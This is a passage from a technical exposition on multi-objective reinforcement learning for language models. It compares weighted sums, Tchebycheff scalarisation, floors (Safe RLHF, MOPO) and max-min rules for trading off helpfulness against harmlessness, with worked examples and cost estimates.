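In a decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state picks one of $A$ actions in each state, so there are $A^S$ such policies. With eight states and seven actions, there are already 5,764,801 policies. For a language model, the states are the texts written so far, so $S$ is enormous. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different texts of ten tokens.

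Most of these policies don't matter, because the frontier depends only on its corners. Suppose a model has two possible responses to each of 100 prompts, which gives it $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. With two objectives, each prompt switches from one response to the other at most once as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, so the frontier has at most 101 corners. With three objectives, each prompt switches along a line drawn across the triangle of weight vectors. A hundred lines can cut a triangle into as many as 5,051 regions, and a different policy is best in each. In general, $n$ prompts and $m$ objectives allow up to

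$$\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{i}$$

corners, which for 100 prompts and five objectives is 4,087,976.

The frontier also includes the mixtures between corners. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, point out that there can be infinitely many mixtures even with two rewards, so no algorithm can list them all. An algorithm can instead describe the corners and the faces that join them, or approximate the frontier.

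### Moving from corner to corner

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) takes the first approach. Li, Ju and Shroff assume that the states and actions are finite, that the developer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, and that the process has some chance of starting in any state. They then prove that two deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ in only one state.

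The edge between neighbouring corners is straight, and its points come from blending the action probabilities of the two policies. These blends trace a straight line if the policies differ in only one state, but a curve if they differ in several, except for a vanishingly small set of transition probabilities and rewards. Each corner's neighbours are therefore among the $S(A-1)$ policies that change one action in one state. With eight states and seven actions, the algorithm has to check 48 policies at each corner instead of 5.8 million.

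The two-state example from Lu, Herman and Yu illustrates the search. It has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and $ab$ is the policy that takes $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second. The values are (4, 8.5) for $ab$, (6.5, 8) for $aa$, (12.5, 2) for $ba$ and (10, 2.5) for $bb$. The process always starts in the first state, which breaks one of the assumptions, but the method still works here.

An ordinary single-reward solver, run with a small weight on the first objective, returns $ab$. Changing one action gives $aa$ or $bb$. The edge from $ab$ to $aa$ lies on the upper right side of the reward set, so it belongs to the frontier, while the edge from $ab$ to $bb$ lies on the lower left side and does not. The algorithm moves to $aa$, whose only new neighbour is $ba$. The edge between them also belongs to the frontier. The only new edge from $ba$ leads to $bb$ and lies on the lower left side,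 so the search ends, having found all three corners of the frontier.

With three or more objectives, the algorithm must also work out which flat faces between the corners belong to the frontier. Li and colleagues found a case with only four states and three actions in which a corner belongs to the frontier but none of the two-dimensional faces that meet there do. Only one edge connects that corner to the rest of the frontier, and the algorithm can't identify that edge from the corners alone.

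The algorithm solves a single-reward problem only once, at the start, whereas an older method, Optimistic Linear Support, solves one for each new weight vector it tries. Li and colleagues recovered every face of the frontier in tests with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives. But the algorithm needs one round per corner, so a frontier with four million corners takes four million rounds. Even one round is infeasible for a language model, because each neighbouring policy changes a single token after a single exact text, and there are far too many such policies to evaluate.

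### Approximate frontiers

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, ask how many solutions are needed to approximate the whole frontier. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they look for a set of solutions such that, for every possible solution, some member of the set is at least as good on every objective, to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$.

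A fairly small set of policies can approximate the whole frontier. Suppose every reward lies between 1 and 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the upper end of each band is 1.1 times the lower end, 49 bands cover each axis. The bands divide reward space into cells, and keeping one policy from each occupied cell is enough, since any other policy in that cell is at most 10% better on any objective. There are 2,401 cells for two objectives, 117,649 for three and about 282 million for five. The size of the set is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$, but exponential in the number of objectives. The method needs positive rewards. Reward models often give negative scores, so a developer would have to shift them first, and the shift changes what a 10% shortfall means.

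Finding the set can be much harder than proving that it exists. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that the set can be constructed efficiently exactly when a simpler problem can be solved efficiently. In that problem, an algorithm is given a target for each objective and must either return a solution that meets all the targets or establish that no solution beats them all by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. When the solutions form a convex set and the objectives are linear, this problem is essentially no harder than optimising one objective.

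Chatterjee and colleagues apply this result to decision processes with discounted rewards, which meet both conditions if policies may randomise. Computing an approximate frontier then takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions and in $1/\varepsilon$, but again exponential in the number of objectives.

Forbidding randomisation removes this guarantee. Suppose five prompts are equally common and each has two possible responses, one that earns points only for helpfulness and one that earns points only for harmlessness. The prompts are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points, and the developer wants a total of 15 on each objective. A model that may randomise can reach this on average by tossing a fair coin for every prompt. A deterministic model has to split the five numbers into two groups with equal sums, here 8 and 7 against 6, 5 and 4. With many prompts and large numbers, this is the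 partition problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that checking whether a deterministic policy without memory can reach a given reward vector is NP-complete, and *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is true even with two objectives.

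### Ruling out regions

In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) nevertheless search for frontiers of deterministic policies, which may bend inwards. Their algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), repeatedly runs a solver to find a policy that beats a given point on every objective, and uses each result to rule out part of reward space.

The earlier example has four actions with rewards (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3), and no randomising. IPRO first maximises each objective alone, which finds (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). It also minimises each objective, which gives 0.5 and 0. Any Pareto optimal policy it has not yet found must have rewards in the box from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5).

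IPRO then queries the solver for a policy that is strictly better than (0.5, 0) on both objectives, and the solver returns (0.65, 0.3). No policy is better than this one on both objectives, and IPRO can ignore any policy that (0.65, 0.3) dominates. Two smaller boxes remain, one from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.65, 0.5) and one from (0.65, 0) to (1, 0.3). The solver finds no policy in either, so the search ends after three queries. It has found all three Pareto optimal actions, including (0.65, 0.3), which no weighted sum selects.

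The boxes also limit how far any undiscovered policy can be from the nearest one already found, measured by the largest difference on any objective. In the example this limit starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3, then 0.15, then zero if IPRO checks the larger box first. A developer can therefore stop early and know how much the search may have missed. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO reaches any positive tolerance $\tau$ in finitely many steps. If the range of each objective is $k$ times the tolerance, the number of steps is at most

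$$k^m - (k-1)^m.$$

For $k=10$ this is 19 with two objectives, 271 with three and 40,951 with five, and each step is a full optimisation problem.

These guarantees assume that the solver is always right. For deterministic policies with memory, the solver's task is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues use neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which can fail to find a policy that exists. If a later result contradicts an earlier one, IPRO corrects its boxes. But a policy that the solver never finds produces no contradiction, and the limit on the error is then wrong.

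Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulation in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against fuel, and whose frontier bends inwards in places. With two of the three learning algorithms used as its solver, IPRO left no gap, while two methods based on weighted sums left average gaps of 5.2 and 28.6. On Minecart, a simulated mining task designed to have a convex frontier, the weighted-sum methods had gaps of 0.42, smaller than IPRO's 0.54 to 1.11. The true frontier was estimated by pooling the results of all the methods, so a policy that every method missed does not count as an error.

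### Counting weight vectors

Developers of language models usually choose a grid of weights and train a model at each point. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, the grid for $m$ objectives has $\binom{m+9}{m-1}$ points. Lee and colleagues report that eleven MORLHF runs on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, took 101.94 hours on an A100 GPU, or about 9.3 hours each. In the following table, only the first row is measured, and the others are calculated by assuming that every run takes the same time.

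| Objectives | Weight vectors | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101.94 |
| 3 | 66 | 612 |
| 4 | 286 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 9,277 |

The last figure is more than a year on one GPU and is probably too low, because running five reward models takes more compute than running two. For three objectives, Lee and colleagues evaluated 13 weight vectors rather than 66.

Steps of 0.1 are also coarse. Halving them raises the number of weight combinations for five objectives from 1,001 to 10,626. The guarantee that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove for convex problems requires a much finer grid. With two objectives and a tolerance of 10%, the grid uses whole-number weights from 0 to 160 on each objective, which covers only solutions whose two rewards are within a factor of two of each other. This is a worst case, and a smooth frontier may need far fewer weights, but a developer can't know this before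 training.

### What training misses

A grid of weights helps only if each run finds the best policy for its weights. Training can instead stop at a local optimum, as in the two-token model that always ends up refusing. Suppose each run independently has a 95% chance of success. All eleven runs then succeed with probability 0.57, and all 66 with probability 0.03. A failed run may look like a real gap in the frontier.

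One sign of trouble is that one trained model in the grid dominates another. Without a KL penalty, exact maximisation with positive weights would rule this out. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that many points on their own method's frontier were dominated by others. They attribute this to the reward models for summary quality and faithfulness, which score responses almost independently, so there is little trade-off between the two. Imperfect training, noisy evaluation or a KL penalty could also contribute.

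Training one network for all the weights avoids the separate runs, but when two rewards compete, their gradients may have opposite signs and cancel in the parameters that both objectives share, as Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) explain in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks also performed poorly when one objective had almost no weight. On Deep Sea Treasure, for example, some produced outliers at weights that ignore fuel.

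The network may also be too limited to represent the best policy for every weight vector. Terekhov and Gulcehre first gave each objective its own output layer and used the weights to blend the outputs, but this was not expressive enough, so they had to blend the features inside the network instead. They also note that when no parameter setting can represent all the best policies, the result depends on how often each weight vector appears in training.

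For example, suppose the possible responses to the risky request are the full explanation A at (1, 0), the improved guarded answer B at (0.6, 0.6) and the refusal C at (0, 1). Suppose also that the network can learn only two of them, along with a rule for choosing between them based on the user's weights. If the weight on helpfulness varies evenly from 0 to 1 in training, A and C earn an average weighted reward of 0.75, while A and B earn 0.68, so the network should drop the guarded answer. If the weight varies only from 0.3 to 0.7, A and B earn 0.61 and A and C earn 0.60, so it should keep the guarded answer and drop the refusal.

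Lee and colleagues observed a similar sensitivity in a large model, though limited capacity was not necessarily the cause. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the frontier for humour and helpfulness. Training mostly on weights near the extremes recovered that frontier.

### When the scores are uncertain

A developer can only estimate a model's true reward vector from its average scores on a sample of prompts. If the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer samples 500 responses from each model, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.06. Two models whose true scores differ by 0.05 can easily be ranked in the wrong order. The measured frontier also tends to look better than the real one, because a model with lucky scores is more likely to appear undominated. Li and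 colleagues acknowledge that errors in evaluating policies could shift the frontier their exact method computes, and leave the problem to future work. The reward models may also be wrong, which sampling more prompts would not fix.

Dominance becomes less useful for ruling out models as the number of objectives grows. If the scores of two models on $m$ objectives are independent and never tie, the probability that one model dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$, which is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. Among 100 such models, the average number that no other model dominates is about 5 with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. This number is higher when the objectives conflict and lower when they agree. Noise adds to the problem, because an error in one of five scores can hide the fact that one model dominates another.

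## Alternatives to the weighted sum

No choice of weights gives the guarded answer B, with rewards (0.4, 0.4), the highest weighted sum. A developer who wants B, and will not choose at random between the full explanation and the refusal, needs a non-linear rule for combining the objectives. The usual rules minimise the largest shortfall from an ideal, maximise one reward while holding the others above a floor, or maximise the lowest reward. Each can select B, but is less convenient than adding rewards together.

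### The largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from the ideal point, which lists the best value $V_i^*$ that any policy attains on each objective taken alone. In the version that Qiu and colleagues adapt to reinforcement learning, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TCH}_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \max_i\; w_i\big(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $\iota$ is a small positive number. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so a gain on any other objective leaves the score unchanged.

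For the risky request, the ideal point is (1, 1), since A has the best helpfulness and C the best harmlessness. If the weights are equal and $\iota$ is ignored, A scores 0.5 because it falls short by 0 on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness. C also scores 0.5. B falls short by 0.6 on both objectives and scores 0.3. Lower scores are better, so B is the best choice if the model must always give the same response. This holds for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

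If the model may randomise, it can do better than B. Choosing A with probability $p$ and C otherwise gives weighted shortfalls of $w(1-p)$ and $(1-w)p$, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = w$. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the model therefore gives the full explanation 70% of the time, whereas under a weighted sum with the same weight it gives it every time. Qiu and colleagues find that the weighted sum lacks this control over flat faces.

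The rule also reaches every Pareto optimal policy, whatever the shape of the frontier and even when policies must be deterministic. Suppose a Pareto optimal policy has shortfalls $d_i = V_i^* + \iota - V_i$, and each weight is set in proportion to $1/d_i$. The small $\iota$ keeps every $d_i$ above zero, so $1/d_i$ is defined. The policy's weighted shortfalls are then all equal. Any policy with an equal or lower score must fall short by at most $d_i$ on every objective, so it is at least as good on all of them. Since no policy dominates the first one, the two must have identical reward vectors.

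Conversely, a policy that minimises the largest shortfall is always weakly Pareto optimal, but it may not be Pareto optimal unless its reward vector is the only one that attains the minimum. In the five-action example, with $\iota = 0.01$, action 2 ties with action 4 once the weight on the first reward passes about 0.98, although action 4 dominates it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the weights alone when this has happened, and that comparing estimated values to find out may be numerically unstable.

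A smooth version of the rule, which Xi Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this ambiguity. It replaces the maximum with

$$\mathrm{STCH}_{\mathbf{w}}^{\mu}(\pi) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right),$$

which exceeds the original score by at most $\mu \log m$. Every objective now contributes something, so a dominated policy always scores worse than the policy that dominates it, provided that all the weights are positive. For stochastic policies, Qiu and colleagues prove that positive weights yield exactly the Pareto optimal policies, whatever the value of $\mu$.

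If policies are deterministic, $\mu$ must be small. With $\mu = 0.1$ and equal weights, B still wins because it has the lowest score, 0.37 against 0.50 for A and C. With $\mu = 1$, B scores 0.993 and the other two score 0.974, so B loses as it does under the weighted sum, because that much smoothing makes the two rules behave almost alike.

### The cost of learning under the rule

The maximum is awkward to optimise because its slope jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst. Qiu and colleagues get round this by introducing a second weight vector $\mathbf{u}$ and solving

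$$\min_\pi \max_{\mathbf{u}} \sum_{i=1}^m u_i w_i\big(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

The developer's weights $\mathbf{w}$ stay fixed, while the algorithm moves $\mathbf{u}$ towards whichever objective is furthest behind. In each round it also improves one auxiliary policy per objective, to estimate the unknown $V_i^*$, and then finds the best main policy for a weighted sum whose weights, $u_i w_i$, change from round to round. It finally returns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

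For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $m$ objectives, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best score for one weight vector takes at most on the order of $mH^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, two objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this expression equals 800 million, though real problems may need far fewer episodes.

A second algorithm explores the environment once, without knowing any weights, and then computes a policy for each weight vector from the stored data. The exploration takes about $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the same example, that is 50 times as many as the first algorithm needs for one weight vector, so exploring once takes fewer episodes in total only if a developer wants policies for more than about 50 weight vectors.

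Neither bound is useful for a language model, because $S$ counts every possible partial text. The main advantage of Tchebycheff scalarisation is that it covers more of the frontier than a weighted sum, but this holds only when policies must be deterministic, and both algorithms return random mixtures of policies. Qiu and colleagues leave efficient learning of deterministic policies as an open question.

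### A test on non-convex frontiers

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the smooth rule on a simulated city that divides limited resources among competing demands. They trained a single network that takes the weights as an input, and evaluated it without randomness, so a frontier that bends inwards is a real obstacle. For the smaller problems, they could enumerate every allocation and compare the network's hypervolume with the true frontier's.

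The network reached a ratio of 1.000 on a baseline problem with a smooth, convex frontier, but only 0.282 and 0.295 on two problems with non-convex, disconnected frontiers. These were still the best results on those two problems among the four methods tested. Jiang and colleagues considered weighted sums ineffective on non-convex frontiers and tried other rules instead, including ordinary Tchebycheff scalarisation. They say the smooth version worked best on highly non-convex frontiers but give no figures for that comparison.

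The low ratios probably have other causes besides the rule, such as the sparse rewards in both problems. For example, one objective gives no reward until the city has produced more than five units, so a policy that makes three wastes resources. The results also varied a lot. On the problem where the average was 0.282, the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.213.

The experiment also shows a practical difficulty with the rule. Nobody knows the ideal point in advance, so Jiang and colleagues used the best value found so far on each objective. This target moves during training, which they say can cause some instability. They also rescaled each objective to a range of 0 to 1, because shortfalls are comparable only on a common scale. If a developer of language models left one reward model on a scale ten times as wide as another's, the shortfall on the wider scale would nearly always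 be the largest, and the other reward would have little effect on training.

### Floors

Some people would rather say how much harmlessness they insist on than how much helpfulness they would trade for it. They can maximise one primary objective and put a floor $b_k$ under each of the others:

$$\max_\pi V_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_k(\pi) \ge b_k \ \text{ for } k = 2,\dots,m.$$

If helpfulness is the primary objective and harmlessness must be at least 0.3, B is the best single response, because A scores below 0.3 on harmlessness and C is less helpful than B.

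A solution is weakly Pareto optimal, because a policy that was better on every objective would also meet the floors and have a higher primary reward. If the solution is unique, it is Pareto optimal. Every Pareto optimal policy is also a solution when the floors are set to its own values on the other objectives. As with Tchebycheff scalarisation, this holds for deterministic policies and for frontiers of any shape.

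The floors are hard to choose. Floors set too low have no effect, and the model just maximises the primary reward. If they are too high, no policy meets them all, and the developer may discover this only after training has failed.

The standard way to enforce a floor on an objective $V_k$ is to give it a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and train on $V_1 + \sum_k \lambda_k V_k$. The algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ while $V_k is below its floor and lowers it when $V_k$ is above. With two objectives, a multiplier of $\lambda$ is equivalent to a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the primary one. For stochastic policies, any trade-off reached with floors is therefore also optimal for some weighted sum, but with floors the algorithm finds the weights.

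Setting a floor on one reward and letting an algorithm adjust its Lagrange multiplier, the weight on that reward, can save a lot of trial and error. Suppose the model chooses among A, B and C, starts from equal probabilities, and trains with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. Keeping average harmlessness at or above 0.4 requires a multiplier of about 0.96. With a multiplier of 1.0, average harmlessness would be 0.49, and with 0.9 it would be 0.28. A developer adjusting weights by hand could easily miss the target, while an algorithm that keeps correcting the multiplier converges to it.

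### MOPO

*Safe RLHF* (2023), from researchers at Peking University, had already applied constrained optimisation to language models. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score while capping the average harm score. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a method of the same name (MOPO) that removes the reward models and trains directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. They object to asking users for weights, because it is hard to say what a preference for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means.

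A floor in MOPO is a win rate. A floor of 0.6 for harmlessness requires that, on average, people would judge the model's response more harmless at least 60% of the time when they compare it with a response from the policy that produced the dataset. A win rate is easier to interpret than a reward model's score, but it is relative to that policy, so a 60% win rate is a low standard if the responses in the dataset are careless.

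For a given set of Lagrange multipliers, the best policy has the same exponential form as under a weighted sum with a KL penalty. The response's win rate on the primary objective, plus its win rate on each objective with a required minimum times that objective's multiplier, replaces the weighted reward. The algorithm alternates between computing this policy and adjusting the multipliers, using only the stored comparisons. Finally, it trains the language model to imitate the resulting policy.

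MOPO also allows for errors in the win rates, which are estimated from a limited dataset. A moderate error in the primary win rate does little harm as long as better responses still rank higher, but an error in a floored win rate can mean that the model meets the floor in the data and misses it in use. MOPO therefore replaces each floored estimate with a pessimistic one, calculated by shifting weight towards the responses that do worst on that objective, within a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, if two equally likely responses have harmlessness win rates of 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.70. A permitted divergence of 0.02 allows weights of about 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the estimate to 0.66. A larger permitted divergence gives more protection against errors but leaves less room to improve the primary objective.

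Agnihotri and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic problems with known frontiers, in which the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO missed large parts of the frontier whether its labels came from one reward, from the pairs on which both rewards agreed, or from a weighted sum. Maximising the first reward while keeping the second at or above a set minimum came close to the frontier, and so did MOPO.

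These tests are weaker evidence about weighted sums than they seem. In one, the rewards are $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$. Raising $y$ improves the first reward up to $y = 0.25$ and always lowers the second, so the Pareto-optimal responses lie between 0 and 0.25. Both rewards are concave in $y$, and as the weight on the first rises from 0 to 1, the best response moves continuously through this whole range. Exact maximisation of a weighted sum would therefore find all of these responses, so the gaps must have come from the way the DPO runs used the weighted sum.

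In the other test, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$, and the frontier of single responses does bend inwards. The best response under a weighted sum is always $y = 0$ or $y = 1$. At $x = 0$, maximizing the first reward with a floor of about −0.405 on the second gives $y = 0.5$, which earns 0.25 on the first. But a policy that picks $y = 1$ with probability 0.58 and $y = 0$ otherwise meets the same floor on average and earns an average of about 0.58 on the first reward. The floor therefore does better than a weighted sum only if every response has to meet it.

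Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), describes using MOPO to fine-tune language models of 1.3 billion parameters, including phi-1.5, on assistant replies and summaries of Reddit posts. He reports that these models earned higher rewards than models trained with the baseline methods and dominated them. The version published in 2026 reports experiments with models of seven billion parameters. Both results concern only the models that the researchers trained, so they don't show that MOPO reached the best trade-offs available. The thesis claims that MOPO achieves Pareto optimality "provably", but the 2026 version omits that word from the same sentence. Both versions say that the solution is on the frontier only if the developer sets suitable floors.

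### The lowest reward

A more cautious developer can maximise the lowest of the expected rewards, $\min_i V_i(\pi)$. Among single responses, B is again the best, with a lowest reward of 0.4 compared with 0 for A and C. The developer doesn't have to choose weights or floors, and the rule suits cases where the objectives stand for people and nobody should do too badly.

It may seem to have nothing to do with weighted sums, but if policies may randomise, some set of weights does the same job. The lowest entry of a reward vector is also the lowest weighted sum that any weights could give it, because the harshest choice puts all the weight on that entry. The problem is therefore to maximise over policies the minimum over weights. Both the reward set and the simplex are convex, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order to be reversed:

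$$\max_\pi \min_{\mathbf{w}} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_\pi \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi).$$

The right-hand side finds the weights that make the best policy's weighted sum as small as possible. With A and C, the best weighted sum is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at $w = 0.5$. The lower of the coin toss's two average rewards is also 0.5. At these weights A and C tie with the toss, so the developer still has to find the right mixture or add a term, such as a KL penalty, that makes the optimum unique. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) builds a learning algorithm on this conversion.

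*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to groups of people rather than to qualities of a response. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. According to the paper, the method raised win rates by more than 16% on average and by over 33% for minority groups compared with RLHF on a single reward model, with no loss for the majority.

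The max-min rule depends on the scores having comparable zero points as well as comparable units. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score doesn't change which policy wins under a weighted sum, because every policy's total rises equally, or under Tchebycheff scalarisation, because the ideal point moves with the policies. It does change the winner under the max-min rule: A becomes (1, 1), B becomes (0.4, 1.4) and C becomes (0, 2), so A wins with a lowest reward of 1. Reward models learn from comparisons, which fix only the differences between scores, so their zero points are arbitrary and a developer has to set them deliberately.

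Ranking policies by their lowest score also fails when no policy can improve the lowest-scoring objective. If every policy scores 0.1 on humour and more on everything else, they all tie, even if some are more helpful than others.

### Averages or single responses

The rules so far apply to average rewards, but a developer can also apply them to each response and average the results. As in the commuter example, the choice matters only for non-linear rules. For those rules, the two procedures can give opposite answers, as the coin toss between A and C shows. In the table, lower is better for the largest shortfall, and higher is better in the other rows.

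| Rule | B | Coin toss, judged on averages | Coin toss, judged on each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest weighted shortfall, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, with a floor of 0.4 on harmlessness | 0.4 | 0.5 | fails the floor |

The toss beats B under every rule when the rules are applied to average scores. When they are applied to each response separately, B wins under every rule except the weighted sum, because each response from the toss scores zero on one objective.

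Whether a constraint should apply to the average or to each response depends on whether a good response can make up for a bad one. A limit on average length can make sense, since a long answer to one user does no harm if the others are short. A minimum for average harmlessness is more doubtful, because a model could meet it while failing on every one of the few prompts it was meant for.

For a language model, the response-by-response version is also easier to train. Each response gets its scores once, at the end, so the developer can combine them by any formula, such as taking the lower one, and use the result as an ordinary single reward. However, the resulting policy may not be Pareto optimal in the usual sense, which compares averages; for example, the coin toss dominates B.

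Applying a non-linear rule to averages is harder, because the value of a response then depends on how the model behaves on other prompts. For example, if the rule takes the minimum of average helpfulness and average harmlessness, only improving the lower one helps. At any moment training follows a weighted sum, but the weights depend on the current averages, so the algorithm has to track those averages across prompts.

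### Why the Bellman equation fails

When a task gives rewards along the way, a non-linear rule for combining objectives can make the best continuation from a state depend on the rewards already received, even in a single episode. The Bellman equation ignores this dependence because it splits the value of a plan into the reward for the current step plus the value of what follows.

Suppose a system randomly receives a reward of (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the first step, then chooses between the same two rewards in the second. To maximize the lower of its two totals, it should choose the reward it did not get first, which brings both totals to 1. But both second-step rewards have a lowest entry of 0, so an algorithm that solves that step separately rates them equally. Including the rewards earned so far in the state solves the problem, but it can greatly increase the number of states.

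When the rule applies to averages, even a record of past rewards may not be enough. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley show this in *The Impact of Environmental Stochasticity on Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a trader who flies from planet A to planet B and back. The trader must minimize the average time taken while keeping at least an 88% chance of completing the trip. Either direct route succeeds 90% of the time. On the way out, the safe route takes 12 units of time, while the direct route takes 6 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. On the way home, the safe route takes 10 units and the direct route averages 7.9. Teleporting is instant but succeeds only 85% of the time.

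The best plan is to fly direct on the way out and take the safe route home, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. An algorithm that works backwards from the end of the trip doesn't find this plan. It first selects the direct route home from planet B, because that route is faster than the safe one and its 90% chance of success is above the 88% threshold. Flying direct both ways would succeed only 81% of the time, so the algorithm then has to select the safe route out. The resulting plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units on average, so the best plan dominates it.

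Knowing the past would not help the trader at planet B, because every trader who gets there has flown out successfully, whichever route they took. The reason to fly home safely is that other flights failed on the way there, and a rule about averages includes those failures too.

### Whether one reward is enough

These difficulties bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning needs more than one reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising a single scalar reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. In their view, a scalar is general enough because it can express a weighted combination of objectives, and a system needs some way to rank its options because it must eventually choose one action.

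Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number cannot account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence. They also argue that relying on a scalar reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even where it produces intelligent behaviour. A vector of rewards keeps the objectives separate, so a system can adapt when people's priorities change and can use non-linear rules to combine the objectives.

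Whether a single reward can express the rule depends partly on whether the rule applies to individual responses or to averages. A developer who wants the lower of two scores to be high in every response can use that lower score as the reward. No scalar reward on responses works for a developer who wants the lower of the two average scores to be high. That developer ranks the coin toss above both A and C, but the toss's expected reward is the average of the rewards for A and C, which can't exceed both.

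A scalar reward with equal weights still makes the toss optimal, though tied with A and C, and if randomising is allowed, every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some weights. But those weights are found by solving the multi-objective problem, and they depend on everything else the model can do. If refusals became slightly useful and earned 0.2 for helpfulness, the max-min weight on helpfulness would rise from 0.5 to about 0.56. A developer who had fixed the scalar reward at equal weights would then get a model that always refuses.

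## Training on one fixed weighting

Once a developer has chosen weights for the rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning can train a language model on the weighted sum, as MORLHF does. The chosen weights may differ a good deal from the rewards' effective weights in training.

### From comparisons to a combined reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the usual procedure, which begins with a separate set of human judgements for each objective. In BeaverTails, a public dataset they use, each pair of answers to a question has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the more harmless one, and the two labels can mark different answers.

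The developer then fits a reward model to each set. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, about 73% of people should prefer it, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95% should. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under this formula.

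In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and every reward model scores every answer. The developer puts the scores on a common scale, multiplies them by the weights, adds them up and subtracts the KL penalty. The training algorithm then makes answers with high totals more probable, and the cycle repeats with new answers. The developer can reuse the same reward models for every weight vector.

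### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose a developer gives equal weights to helpfulness and harmlessness scores that are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, respectively. An answer that scores 2 points higher than another on helpfulness (2 standard deviations) but 3 points lower on harmlessness (0.3 standard deviations) gets a lower total. Harmlessness accounts for 99% of the variance of the sum. If the scores are normally distributed, the sum ranks two randomly chosen answers in the same order as harmlessness 97% of the time and in the same order as helpfulness 53% of the time.

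Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this. It has the same effect as weighting the raw scores 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.09 for harmlessness. Subtracting the average makes no difference when optimizing a weighted sum. The scores' overall size does matter, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving the strength of the KL penalty.

A wide spread of scores is weak evidence that an objective is important. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 10 points between two answers means that more than 99.99% of people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Reward models therefore tend to produce widely spread scores on objectives where annotators agree. Harmlessness may be one of these simply because dangerous answers are easy to recognise.

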